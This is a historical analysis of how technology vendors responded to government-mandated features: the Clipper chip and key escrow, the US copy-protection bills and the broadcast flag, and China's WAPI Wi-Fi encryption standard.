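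Many people also doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. NIST answered that the administration had said it would not propose laws to limit encryption, but this was a statement of current policy, and the FBI had argued for a ban only two years earlier. When Congress legislated in 1994, it gave police less than they wanted. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act required telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps, but a company had to decrypt a customer's call only if it had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to undo it.

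### The vendors on each side

Two chip companies took part from the start: Mykotronx, which designed Clipper, and VLSI Technology, which fabricated it. NIST said the government chose Mykotronx for its experience with custom encryption chips, its secure premises and its security-cleared staff, and VLSI for its ability to make chips that resist reverse engineering. Other manufacturers could apply if they met the same requirements. The standard gave the two companies government-backed demand with little competition, which one industry commenter complained was unfair.

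AT&T had committed to the chip, but Kehl and colleagues also list it as a member of two groups that raised objections in the following weeks, alongside companies such as Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard. One was a group of 26 large computer companies, which criticised the economics of the plan through their trade association, the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association. The other was a coalition of companies and privacy groups, which wrote to President Clinton with concerns about privacy and constitutional rights. AT&T may have been hedging. It was also a very large company, and the division that sold secure telephones to the government had different interests from the rest.

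In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in the escrow scheme that could defeat the government's access. Some AT&T executives did not understand why the company's own laboratory would publish it, but Bell Laboratories' managers backed him. By January 1995 AT&T was working with a semiconductor manufacturer on a new, much stronger chip, and an analyst told the *Wall Street Journal* that Clipper was "dead".

Computer and software companies had three main complaints about Clipper. The first was that foreign customers had no reason to buy a product when US agencies held the keys to it. The second was cost. The White House (1993) had promised "relatively inexpensive" devices, but vendors could increasingly encrypt in software, which costs almost nothing to copy, while Clipper would have required them to buy a special chip for every unit. The third was secrecy, because companies would have to vouch to customers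 for a cipher they could not inspect.

Microsoft and RSA Data Security did the most to organise the opposition. According to Jarvis and Martin, Bill Gates and RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, spent a day planning how to overturn the encryption rules, and Gates directed Bidzos to lobbyists with access to Clinton's circle. RSA made its money by licensing encryption, so a free government cipher in every telephone and computer would have competed with its products as well as creating a privacy problem. This helps to explain why RSA persisted, though it does not make the company's objections wrong.

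### The 320 comments

NIST published the draft standard in July 1993 and received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. The "industry" group included large computer firms, smaller ones, four trade associations and two professional societies. NIST acknowledged that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. Its published analysis counted the objections:

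| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government has not announced how escrow will work | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher is secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| American firms will become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| A standard is premature until encryption policy is settled | 8 | 181 |
| The public needs a guarantee that other encryption will stay legal | 5 | 200 |
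| Software would be more useful and cheaper than hardware | 4 | 7 |
| No user has asked for this | 4 | 17 |
| Equipment or administration will cost too much | 2 | 9 |
| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The individuals' figures mostly reflect one campaign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group founded in 1990, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from outside government, and most of them repeated its points. The industry column is more informative about vendors. More than a third of the industry organisations raised foreign competition, compared with a tenth of the individuals, so this was distinctively a business argument. But more vendors complained about the secret cipher and the missing details than about foreign competition. A call for comments on a technical standard invites such complaints, and the count does not show which objection mattered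 most to a company's board.

Kehl and colleagues write that only two of the 320 comments were positive. This is a stronger claim than NIST's because it also covers comments from government bodies. Seven federal organisations did complain about the missing details, and one declined to support the standard because replacing or modifying its equipment would be burdensome.

NIST made only technical and editorial corrections in response to the comments. It attributed much of the opposition to people misunderstanding or not believing the word "voluntary", and recommended approval. The standard took effect in March 1994. NIST expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

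### Key recovery in exchange for export licences

Officials next tried to make escrow acceptable by changing who held the keys. From 1994 they proposed schemes in which vendors could choose their own software and ciphers, and government-certified private companies would store the keys. In return, the administration would relax export controls. It later renamed escrow "key recovery" and presented it as something customers would want in case they lost their keys.

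Companies had some reason to want key recovery. Lawfare's *Echoes From the Past on Encryption* quotes the FBI director, Louis Freeh, predicting in 1997 that "rational thinking corporations" would insist on it for stored data. A company that lost the key to its encrypted accounts could no longer read them. But once a phone call is over, only someone who recorded it needs the key, so the business case was weakest for the communications police most wanted to hear.

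Export relief was a more valuable offer, because by then the 40-bit limit was hurting vendors badly. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus had responded to the limit by selling weaker versions of their products abroad, much as chip makers do when faced with a performance threshold. Many companies could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to everybody, including Americans. In 2015, fifteen years after vendors had stopped needing export-grade encryption, researchers found that attackers could still force some phones and websites to fall back on it.

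Vice President Al Gore announced on 1 October 1996 that vendors could export 56-bit encryption, such as DES, after a single government review if they committed to building and marketing products with key recovery. The previous limit was 40 bits, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values. Licences lasted six months, and a company that could not show progress towards key recovery might lose its licence. After two years, the administration would again refuse exports above 40 bits unless the product had key recovery.

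Eleven companies, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and RSA, formed the Key Recovery Alliance that month under IBM's leadership. It grew to more than fifty members. A spokeswoman for Gore said the administration had "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us".

It is doubtful that the alliance's members meant to deliver. RSA had joined, but in September 1997 Bidzos wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. Decades later he told Jarvis and Martin that some members had not wanted to say no to the government, while others had sincerely wanted to help. He also said he had always thought the capability should exist, which is hard to reconcile with his article. Joining required little of a vendor and brought an immediate licence, so membership alone is poor evidence of support.

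The bargain was never fully tested. In September 1998, just before the two years were up, the administration let vendors export 56-bit products without a licence and no longer required key recovery plans in return.

### The end of most export limits

By then the case for key recovery had lost support among experts and allied governments. In a 1996 study that Congress had ordered, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that no law bar the making, sale or use of any form of encryption within the United States. It also advised relaxing export controls progressively but not eliminating them, which was less than vendors wanted.

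The following year, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) concluded in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that systems with key recovery are inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same systems without it, and that building one on the scale police wanted was beyond the field's experience. The eleven authors included Blaze and several inventors of modern cryptography. An industry-funded advocacy group had convened them, but their reputations did not depend on the group.

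The plan also needed other governments' support, since a multinational company could not use a recovery system that half its host countries rejected. France supported the US proposals at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them, and the OECD declined to endorse key escrow in 1997. That October, the European Commission rejected it outright and warned that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

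In the United States, vendors pressed the same foreign availability argument that computer makers were using against the MTOPS limits. Their evidence was better because it consisted of products that customers could buy, whereas the computer coalition had relied on forecasts of servers that mostly never appeared. The Software Publishers Association had counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption in nearly 70 countries, with products about as good on average as the American ones. Estimates of the money at stake were much less reliable. The Economic Strategy Institute's 1998 projection that export controls would cost the country between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years was too wide to be of much use.

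Congress was also considering a bill to protect the sale of encryption and loosen export controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, but never became law. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all restrictions on exports of retail encryption products, whatever the key length. The Commerce Department, which had taken over these controls from the State Department in 1996, issued the rule in January 2000. Vendors could then export to individuals, companies and other non-government customers, but limits remained on sales to sanctioned countries and to foreign governments and militaries.

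### Why key escrow failed

Clipper and the wider policy failed at different times, probably for different reasons. The chip had failed commercially by about 1995. Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw he found, because it required expensive hardware for encryption when encryption was becoming nearly free, and because a growing database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target. No company other than AT&T brought a complete product to market. This is better evidence of weak demand than any opinion poll, although reliable sales figures for AT&T's devices would be stronger evidence.

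The flaw embarrassed the government, and the *New York Times* reported it on the front page. Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" to Clipper, but the administration went on promoting escrow for another three years, so technical doubt did not end the policy on its own.

The effect of the public campaign is harder to assess. Privacy groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures on one petition, activists organised a boycott of AT&T, and a CNN/*Time* poll in March 1994 found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. None of this stopped the government from adopting the standard, but it may have deterred other vendors from following AT&T, since they could expect boycotts too.

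Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from the period, including officials, lobbyists, cryptographers and privacy campaigners, to find out what ended the wider policy. They conclude that the decisive factor was the industry's argument that escrow would shut American companies out of foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, cited several causes but said everyone understood that the system could not work if companies did not want to build it.

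These are memories from more than twenty years later, and most of the people the researchers approached did not take part. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the others and thought court rulings had been the main cause. In 1996 a federal judge in California had held that encryption source code was speech under the First Amendment, which threatened the export rules the plan relied on. But McConnell said the cases never came up as relevant in the policy papers his group sent to the President. McConnell was closer to the decision, so his account deserves more weight.

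Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, accepts that the foreign-market argument won but says "nobody looked too closely" at whether it was true. He suggests that a vendor could have stored Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under Turkish court orders. That might have eased customers' fear of the U.S. government, but it would have required an escrow system in every country, and by the end of 1997 the OECD and the European Commission had both declined to support one. Foreign governments largely confirmed the vendors' prediction, although it was self-serving.

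The government's case was also weak because, as Denning later said after defending Clipper in public, the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Encryption did not quickly become a problem after the export limits ended, either. Blaze found that in the then-latest annual wiretap report, police had met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it had not prevented them from getting evidence in any of the six. Investigators could often find the unencrypted message on the sender's or recipient's computer. Those figures predate 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default, and Baker argues that the harm to policing is only now becoming visible.

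The NSA continued to seek access by other means. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme to influence the design of commercial products and insert weaknesses into their encryption, sometimes with the vendor's cooperation. The *New York Times* reported that one such weakness was in a random-number generator that the agency had promoted as an international standard. RSA, which had campaigned against Clipper, had made that generator the default in its encryption software, though this does not show that RSA knew about the weakness. Jarvis and Martin suggest that losing the public argument in the 1990s may have led the NSA to invest more in covert methods, which vendors and customers had no chance to oppose.

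## Copy-protection mandates in the United States, 2001–2005

After police and intelligence agencies sought a way to read what customers encrypted, the next demand for a change inside American computers came from film studios, which wanted devices to block pirated films. In 2001 Senator Ernest Hollings, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, drafted a bill to ban the sale of digital devices without government-approved copy protection. Intel and other vendors fought the bill while building their own copy protection, and the bill never came to a vote. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, adopted a much narrower rule for television receivers, called the broadcast flag. Some of the same vendors had said they could accept such a rule. A court struck down the rule in 2005, before anyone had to comply.

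### What the Hollings bill required

The first version was the U.S. Senate's *Staff Working Draft* (2001), dated 6 August. According to Politech's *Text of Security Systems Standards and Certification Act* (2001), the draft would have banned making, importing or selling any "interactive digital device" that did not use certified security technologies. CDRinfo's *Copy protection bill divides industry* reported that the commerce secretary would certify the technologies. The Home Recording Rights Coalition, a lobby that had defended the video recorder since the early 1980s, pointed out that the definition covered anything that stored or processed digital information, including most wristwatches and microwave ovens.

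On 21 March 2002, Hollings introduced a revised bill, S. 2048, the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. The title reflected his theory that Americans were not buying fast internet connections or digital televisions because studios would not release good films for them. The bill applied to any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, makes them visible or audible, or retrieves them for another device to play. This definition covered a personal computer and its media player, and arguably a graphics chip, but not most watches.

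The bill gave the industries a chance to choose the technology themselves:

1. Device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners had up to 12 months after enactment to agree on a security standard. They also had to agree on "encoding rules", which set out what copying an owner may block.
2. If they agreed, and the FCC found that the result met the bill's conditions, the FCC would turn it into a regulation.
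3. If they did not, the FCC would start work on its own standard within 30 days, consulting the same groups and the Register of Copyrights, and publish it within a year.
4. A year after the final rule, nobody could sell a device that lacked the technology.

If the talks failed, the sales ban would have begun about three years after enactment. The standard had to be reliable, resistant to attack, upgradable and "not cost prohibitive", and any software in it had to be open source. Anyone who sold a non-compliant device, or knowingly removed the protection from one, would have faced the civil and criminal penalties of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which already banned tools for breaking copy protection. The bill also barred studios from using the technology to stop people recording broadcast or cable programmes for use at home.

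### Intel's objections and the studios' reply

Hollings's committee heard from both sides three weeks before he introduced the bill. The hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2006), contains the fullest account of the vendors' case. Intel sent Leslie Vadasz, an executive vice president with more than 40 years in the industry.

Vadasz objected to "abdicating the design decision of our microprocessor", not to the price of copy protection. Michael Eisner, the chief executive of Disney, had said he could not see how an 80-cent chip would impede innovation. When a senator asked Vadasz about the price, he answered that it made no difference whether the part cost five cents or five dollars. Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing a single processor, after spending billions to equip factories, and its success depended on which features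 it included and how quickly it got them to market. Vadasz said that adding a government process to that cycle would bring innovation "to a screeching halt" and might commit Intel to a technology that led nowhere.

Hollings replied that Intel had not minded government involvement when Washington put $900 million into Sematech, a research consortium that helped American chip makers compete with Japan. Vadasz said the money had let the industry keep innovating, whereas a regulation would slow product design. The distinction is fair, but he gave no example of a product that a mandate had delayed.

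Andreas Bechtolsheim, a vice president at the network equipment maker Cisco, said the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to limit copying, had largely destroyed the market for those recorders and still failed to protect music. Eisner had cited the same law as a precedent for what the studios wanted, along with a 1962 law requiring televisions to receive all channels and the part of the 1998 copyright act that required video recorders to respond to a copy-control signal. Vadasz answered that a video recorder does one job, while a computer is a general-purpose machine that the studios would reduce to an expensive DVD player.

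Vadasz also questioned whether the studios knew their own interests. In 1982 their chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, had compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler, but by 2001 Americans were spending about $11 billion a year on videocassettes, more than the $8.35 billion they spent at the box office. Valenti told the senators that he had only wanted a royalty on blank tapes. Peter Chernin, the president of News Corporation, which owned the Fox studio, gave a better answer when he said that a home tape was very different from a perfect digital copy that anyone could send to millions of people.

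Intel's economic comparison was weaker. Vadasz said the information technology industry was more than 20 times the size of the industry it was being asked to protect. In writing, he gave figures of $600 billion for technology and $35 billion for films, a ratio of about 17. The figures also measured different things. The first was total spending on technology goods and services, while the second was the film industry's contribution to gross domestic product, which excludes its purchases from other industries.

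Eisner and Vadasz had the sharpest exchange, over what copy protection could do. Eisner showed a news clip of a 15-year-old downloading films and asked whether technology could stop the copying of unprotected films already online. Vadasz said no. Eisner was incredulous and said the studios would settle for 90 per cent protection. He suspected that technology companies either wanted to charge for copy protection or were content to let piracy boost computer sales. Vadasz denied this.

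In a letter to the committee that evening, Vadasz (2002) explained that no chip or screening system could tell an unprotected film from a home movie sent to a relative, because the two look the same to a computer. Only films that studios protected before release could stay protected. Patrick Leahy (2002), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, took a similar view two weeks later, saying there was no easy technical fix for unprotected works apart from tough enforcement. He said he could not support the Hollings bill, which made its passage much less likely because his committee had authority over copyright law.

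But Vadasz had also helped the case for a mandate. To show that a law was unnecessary, he told the senators that the technology for protecting new releases was already "on the table". When one of them asked whether the industry could comply if Congress required it by the end of the year, he said he believed it could. Hollings ended the panel by treating this as proof that vendors could meet a deadline. He also read out the names on a letter from technology executives promising to cooperate. The letter had arrived the day before, and Eisner did not believe the timing was a coincidence. The signers included Lou Gerstner of IBM and Lawrence Weinbach of Unisys, who had led the computer makers' campaign against export limits.

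### Control by licence

The technology Vadasz had in mind came out of an earlier threat of legislation. In 1995, as DVDs were about to go on sale, the studios asked Congress to require copy protection. According to Vadasz, Intel and other computer companies responded by bringing electronics makers and studios into a joint working group. Vendors developed private systems in these years, two of which are important here.

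Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts the picture on its way from a source such as a disc player to a screen. Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP) encrypts films as they move between devices in the home, for example from a cable box to a recorder. Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba developed DTCP, so people in the industry called it "5C", for five companies.

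Both systems control device makers through secret keys. A television cannot show an encrypted film without the right keys, and the licensing body gives keys only to manufacturers that sign its contract. The contract specifies which outputs a device may have, when it may make copies and how well it must resist tampering. A maker that breaks these terms can be sued. If someone extracts a device's keys and puts them into pirate equipment, the licensing body can add the keys to a revocation list, and other devices will then not send protected films to anything that uses them. A television with revoked keys would still show unprotected material.

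These private systems also relied on the 1998 copyright act, under which a company that copied the keys instead of signing the contract risked a lawsuit. Intel therefore wanted the government to punish people who broke copy protection, but not to decide which products had to include it.

For vendors, the main advantage of licensing over the Hollings bill was that a company with no interest in playing studio films could refuse the licence and build whatever it liked. The bill would have covered its products regardless. The companies that owned the technology could also revise it without waiting for the FCC. The studios, in turn, had to make concessions to get this protection. Robert Perry, a Mitsubishi vice president who spoke for the Home Recording Rights Coalition, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the licences for one common home connection came with encoding rules, which vendors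 had "painfully negotiated" over several years to protect ordinary home recording.

Some companies also had a financial reason to oppose a government mandate. Hollings said that a single standard would eliminate the proprietary systems they were licensing to studios. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2002) praised Vadasz's testimony as courageous but criticised a joint statement by Intel and the media company AOL Time Warner as "pro-DRM". (DRM, or digital rights management, is technology that restricts what people can do with a file.) Intel's two positions are consistent if it objected to government control of its designs and not to copy protection.

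Companies that had to sign licences written by others were less enthusiastic. Perry complained about a draft contract from the cable industry that television makers would need to sign before their sets could connect directly to cable systems. The coalition read it as letting a studio or cable company switch off a television's connections programme by programme, or cut the picture's resolution by three-quarters. About 2.5 million high-definition displays already in American homes relied on an older type of connection that could lose its signal. Chernin said Fox had dropped the idea of switching off connections years earlier, but Perry said it was still in the draft and that studios supported it. He asked for the FCC to publish the contract for comment.

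### The broadcast flag

Licences could not protect free over-the-air television, because its digital broadcasts were unencrypted as a matter of public policy and any receiver could show them. Cable and satellite companies encrypted their signals, but broadcasters had no decryption keys to withhold from manufacturers that refused to sign a contract.

The studios' answer was the broadcast flag, a marker in the digital signal that told a receiver not to let the programme out onto the internet. The marker did not scramble anything, and a receiver that ignored it would work perfectly well. Chernin first wanted the five DTCP companies to make obeying the flag a condition of their licence, with a law to follow for everyone else. They refused, he said, because they feared antitrust trouble and thought the condition would put off potential licensees. That left a government rule, and vendors disagreed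 about whether they could accept one. Four companies gave the committee their views in February 2002:

| Company | Business | Position on government rules |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors; part-owner of DTCP | Against any mandate on chips or computers, but accepted that a very narrow FCC rule for digital television receivers might be necessary |
| Mitsubishi | Televisions | Against the Hollings draft, but open to a narrow rule once the industries had agreed on the technology |
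| Thomson | RCA televisions and Technicolor film services | Preferred a private agreement, but wanted the government to impose standards if talks failed |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Against any law prescribing a technology, and considered protection that needed a new law to work technically unsound |

These positions fit the companies' businesses. Thomson sold televisions to the public but also copied discs and tapes for Disney, Fox and Warner. Mitsubishi needed studios to release high-definition programmes so that people would buy its sets, and Perry wanted a rule that also bound small firms that "skirt the law". Otherwise, manufacturers that obeyed the flag would compete with rivals that did not. Intel's chips went into computers, and it hoped a rule for television receivers would have little effect on computers. Cisco did not name the flag, but its criticism applied to it.

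The FCC adopted the flag in November 2003. From 1 July 2005, equipment that could receive digital broadcasts, including tuner cards for computers, would have to detect the flag and send marked programmes only through outputs and recording systems that the FCC allowed. In August 2004 the FCC approved thirteen protection technologies, among them HDCP, DTCP and Thomson's SmartRight. The rule gave several vendors an official market for their own systems. It also required government approval for new ones, the kind of process Vadasz had warned against.

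The American Library Association and four other library groups brought the case that ended the rule, together with consumer and digital rights organisations including the Electronic Frontier Foundation. No vendor helped bring it. To show that the rule would harm them, the libraries cited North Carolina State University, where librarians helped teachers send broadcast clips over the internet to distance-learning students. The Motion Picture Association of America, Valenti's organisation, joined the case on the FCC's side.

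On 6 May 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously against the FCC. The judges held that the Communications Act gave the agency power over devices only while they were receiving a broadcast, but the flag controlled what a device did with the programme afterwards. Congress had never granted that authority, and the FCC had not claimed it before in its seventy years. When the government had previously required features in televisions, such as the ability to receive all channels, Congress had passed a law first.

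The judges ruled only that the FCC lacked the power to require the flag, not that such a mandate would be unconstitutional or unwise, so Congress could have revived it by granting that power. Supporters tried the following year, but no bill passed. The Hollings bill had declared that protecting digital broadcasts would require a government mandate, but the networks kept broadcasting in high definition without one.

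HDCP spread to most new televisions through the HDMI connector. In September 2010 someone published its master key, from which anyone could generate working device keys, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Revoking individual keys could not fix this, so Intel had to rely on its licence contracts and the 1998 copyright act to keep unlicensed devices off the market.

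## China's compulsory Wi-Fi encryption standard, 2003–2004

In 2002 Intel told the US Senate that a government should not make design decisions for its processors. China's government was the next to try, ordering in late 2003 that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country use WAPI, a Chinese encryption standard with a secret cipher. Foreign vendors could get the cipher only through Chinese companies, many of them competitors. The American chip makers Intel and Broadcom said they would stop selling the affected chips in China. The US government took up their case, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely, six weeks before the final deadline.

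### What the order required

Wi-Fi carries data by radio, so anyone nearby can read it unless the devices encrypt it. The IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the technical standards behind Wi-Fi, introduced its first security scheme in 1999. The scheme used 40-bit keys, the length that American export rules had long allowed, and gave every user of a network the same key. Researchers found serious weaknesses in it. A stopgap followed in 2003, but the permanent fix, a standard called 802.11i, was behind schedule.

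China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group to write an alternative in August 2001. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), a case study that draws on interviews with Chinese officials and companies, lists the computer makers Founder and Lenovo and the network equipment maker Huawei among the group's members. Under the resulting standard, WAPI, a central server checked the identity of the user's device and the access point, the radio unit that connects the device to the network. A cipher then scrambled the data. China published the standard in May 2003. On 26 November, two agencies announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China that did not comply. They gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004.

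Foreign vendors could not comply on their own, because the government classed the cipher as a national secret and released it only to chosen Chinese companies. The government named 11 at first, and press reports in March 2004 gave the number as 24. Foreign vendors had to sign a manufacturing agreement with one of these companies, and chip makers feared that working together would expose their designs. The Chinese companies had no obligation to license anything, and a trade group for American technology firms in Beijing warned that they might charge too much.

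The order would also have cut China off from other countries' networks. *Intel Tells China* (Griffith, 2004) pointed out that WAPI did not work with existing Wi-Fi security, so foreign visitors would have been unable to connect.

### Security and protectionism

China had a good argument about security. In a November 2003 letter to Chinese officials, the IEEE conceded that Wi-Fi security was "not optimal" and offered to share its draft of 802.11i. Edwards, Kerstetter and colleagues (2004) agreed in *BusinessWeek* that the existing protection was weak. They also reported a deeper motive: Beijing feared spying and did not want to depend on foreign suppliers for encryption. Chinese regulators expressed a similar distrust of foreign hardware in 2025, when they questioned Nvidia about the H20.

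It is less clear that WAPI solved the problem. Gao rates it above all the IEEE's schemes, including the cipher in 802.11i, because it used elliptic-curve cryptography. That comparison is unsound because elliptic-curve methods verify identities and set up keys, and WAPI still needed an ordinary cipher to encrypt the data. *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005), a legal analysis, found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi. Outsiders could hardly judge while the cipher was secret, and some suspected a backdoor for the Chinese government.

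American vendors thought the real aim was to build up Chinese chip makers. They cited the tax on chips, which was 17 per cent for imports but effectively 3 per cent for domestic producers, and what had happened with mobile phones. In the late 1990s foreign companies made nearly all the handsets sold in China. Beijing then licensed local makers and closed the market to new foreign ones, so Samsung and LG shared technology with Chinese partners to get in. Within a few years Chinese companies were making tens of millions of phones annually, many for export. Royalties may have been another motive. According to *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)*, a 2006 article, Chinese manufacturers were paying high patent fees to companies like Intel, and WAPI would have made Western vendors pay instead.

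The security concern was real, but it doesn't explain the compulsory partnerships. China could have improved its encryption by publishing the cipher or licensing it directly to foreign vendors. By 2006 it had published the cipher and signalled that it would license foreign companies, so neither keeping the cipher secret nor refusing to license it to them can have been essential to security.

### Who refused and who complied

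Broadcom, which Gao describes as the world's largest maker of wireless network chips, objected first. Its chief executive told Reuters in January 2004 that the company might stay out of China if it had to use the Chinese scheme to sell there, because it risked losing its intellectual property. On 10 March, Intel announced that it would not meet the June deadline. Its chief executive, Craig Barrett, said in April that Intel would sell its Centrino laptop technology in China until 1 June and hoped for a settlement before then.

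Intel gave technical reasons. A spokesman told E-Commerce Times that the company could build chips to the Chinese specification, but that the extra processing and memory would harm the performance of the whole Centrino package. The trade associations talked more about intellectual property. George Scalise, president of the chip makers' lobby SIA, warned that a company that gave in would "open the door for more demands" and end up with competitors using its technology. A Chinese ministry official gave Gao a third explanation, that the Chinese side had asked for royalties Intel would not pay. All three could be true, but the technical one was the least likely to offend the Chinese government, and Intel wanted to keep selling in China.

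The direct revenue at stake was probably small. Neowin's *Intel won't play by China's Wi-Fi rules*, citing an earlier news report, put the Chinese market for wireless network equipment at $24 million. The Register's *Intel asks China to drop local WLAN spec* put the world market at about $3 billion and China's share at "a tiny fraction" of that, but also cited a forecast that Chinese sales would reach $520 million by 2005. Going from $24 million to $520 million would have required more than twentyfold growth in about a year, so the two figures may measure different things.

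Neither figure includes the laptops. Centrino combined a processor with a wireless chip, and Intel warned computer makers that they might need another source of processors for machines sold in China, according to China Economic Review's *Intel rejects China's Wi-Fi standard*. An analyst quoted in the Taipei Times (2004) therefore expected the rule to hurt Intel most. But analysts who spoke to *BusinessWeek* thought Intel had the least to lose, because Centrino was a fraction of its sales, while Broadcom and its smaller rival Atheros depended heavily on Wi-Fi.

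Other vendors prepared to comply. Shen and Shen reported in *TI and Atheros ready to support China's WAPI* that Texas Instruments, Atheros and several Taiwanese companies were willing to build WAPI products. (eWeek listed Texas Instruments among the companies refusing, but Griffith and The Register also reported that it was complying.) An Atheros vice president told *BusinessWeek*, "Telling customers they can't have things isn't good for business." Dell said it had a plan for compliance. Netgear, a maker of home network equipment, formed an alliance with Legend (now Lenovo), and its chief executive expected little trouble.

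By 21 April Linksys, D-Link and Netgear had all made arrangements with certified companies, according to Techdirt's *WLAN Vendors Sign Up WAPI Partners* (2004). Some of those companies were Taiwanese, which let American vendors avoid mainland partners they did not trust. The chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's certification body, had threatened that its members would stop shipping to China after 1 June, but he could not have forced them all to do so.

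### The cabinet letter and the trade talks

American vendors had fought two earlier proposals from Washington, the Clipper chip and the Hollings bill, but this time they could ask Washington for help. They approached the government in the first three months of 2004, according to *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Industry representatives had already spent the previous summer and autumn talking to Chinese officials. In February, SIA and four other business groups met in Washington and called for action.

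In early March, Secretary of State Colin Powell, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, Wu Yi and Zeng Peiyan. They warned that China would be the only country to require a particular encryption standard for general consumer use, and that the rule would isolate its own manufacturers from the world market. They objected most to the partnerships, which they said would force foreign suppliers to transfer technology, apparently in breach of China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their claim that China would be the only country with such a requirement was fair, since the United States had promoted Clipper but never required companies to use it.

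The letter did not say outright that the United States would bring a WTO case, but the threat was plausible. That month, Zoellick told a Senate committee that Washington would use its WTO rights if China did not make more progress on its trade obligations. On 18 March the United States filed its first WTO case against China, over the chip tax. A case over WAPI would have been less certain, because WTO rules give governments some latitude on national security. Vendors were also reluctant to push for one because they feared alienating China, according to Edwards and colleagues.

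Vice President Dick Cheney raised WAPI with Chinese officials in April. On the 21st, Wu Yi met Evans and Zoellick in Washington for the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a regular forum between the two governments. The U.S. Trade Representative's summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), records that China agreed to suspend the WAPI requirement indefinitely, revise the standard in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international standards bodies. Network Computing's *China Backs Off WAPI Proposal* quotes an industry lobbyist as saying that China would also drop the compulsory partnerships.

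According to Gao, the United States promised in return to relax export restrictions on some high-technology products and to support China's effort to win "market economy" status at the WTO. The American summary lists neither promise, though it refers readers to the Commerce Department for results on export controls. If Gao is right, Washington obtained the vendors' relief partly by agreeing to loosen export rules that many vendors already disliked.

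### Vendor leverage and diplomacy

The Register's *China agrees to drop WAPI wireless sec spec* (2004) attributed the postponement to pressure from American companies. This explanation has some merit, because buyers would have had few good alternatives if China had enforced the order without Intel and Broadcom. Founder was the only Chinese computer maker to report certified WAPI products by April, and two ministry officials told Gao that its access points were expensive to produce and incompatible with existing Wi-Fi.

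Chinese manufacturers also had reasons to want a compromise. In *The Political Economy of Standards Coalitions* (2006), the political scientist Scott Kennedy compared WAPI with a more successful Chinese standard for home networking. According to Salon's *Home networking, the Chinese way* (2006), Kennedy argues that WAPI had political backing but very little industry support. Chinese device makers objected because a showdown with the West would hurt their businesses. The home networking standard did better because companies led the work and foreign firms could join. If Kennedy is right, the American refusals worked partly by giving Chinese companies a reason to press their own government.

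Diplomacy probably did more than the vendors' threats to secure the postponement. Broadcom had been threatening to stay out since January without changing Beijing's position, and after Intel's announcement an official of the group behind WAPI said that Intel should "calm down". The refusals were also becoming less effective as other vendors found partners. China gave way at a government meeting where it had other things to gain, after a letter from three senior officials and a new WTO case. Still, the vendors had asked their government to intervene, and the prospect of Intel and Broadcom leaving showed that the dispute would hurt China too. The threats and the diplomacy overlapped too closely to separate their effects with confidence. China also suspended the rule before the vendors' own deadline arrived, so they never had to find out how long they could stay away.

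### WAPI after 2004

The day after the talks, the group behind WAPI said the standard was not cancelled and that China would implement it in a new way. China first tried to make WAPI an international standard, applying to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in July 2004. The United States refused visas to three of China's five representatives for an ISO meeting in Florida that November, and the Chinese delegation walked out of another in Frankfurt when the organisers took WAPI off the agenda.

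In the ballot that closed in March 2006, only 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while 24 of 31 voted for 802.11i. Some opponents said China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and disclosed too little for them to rule out a backdoor. China had published the cipher that January, evidently too late to reassure them. China appealed, accusing the IEEE of "unethical activities", and some ISO members complained of intense IEEE lobbying, but the result stood. China proposed WAPI again a few years later and withdrew the proposal in 2011.

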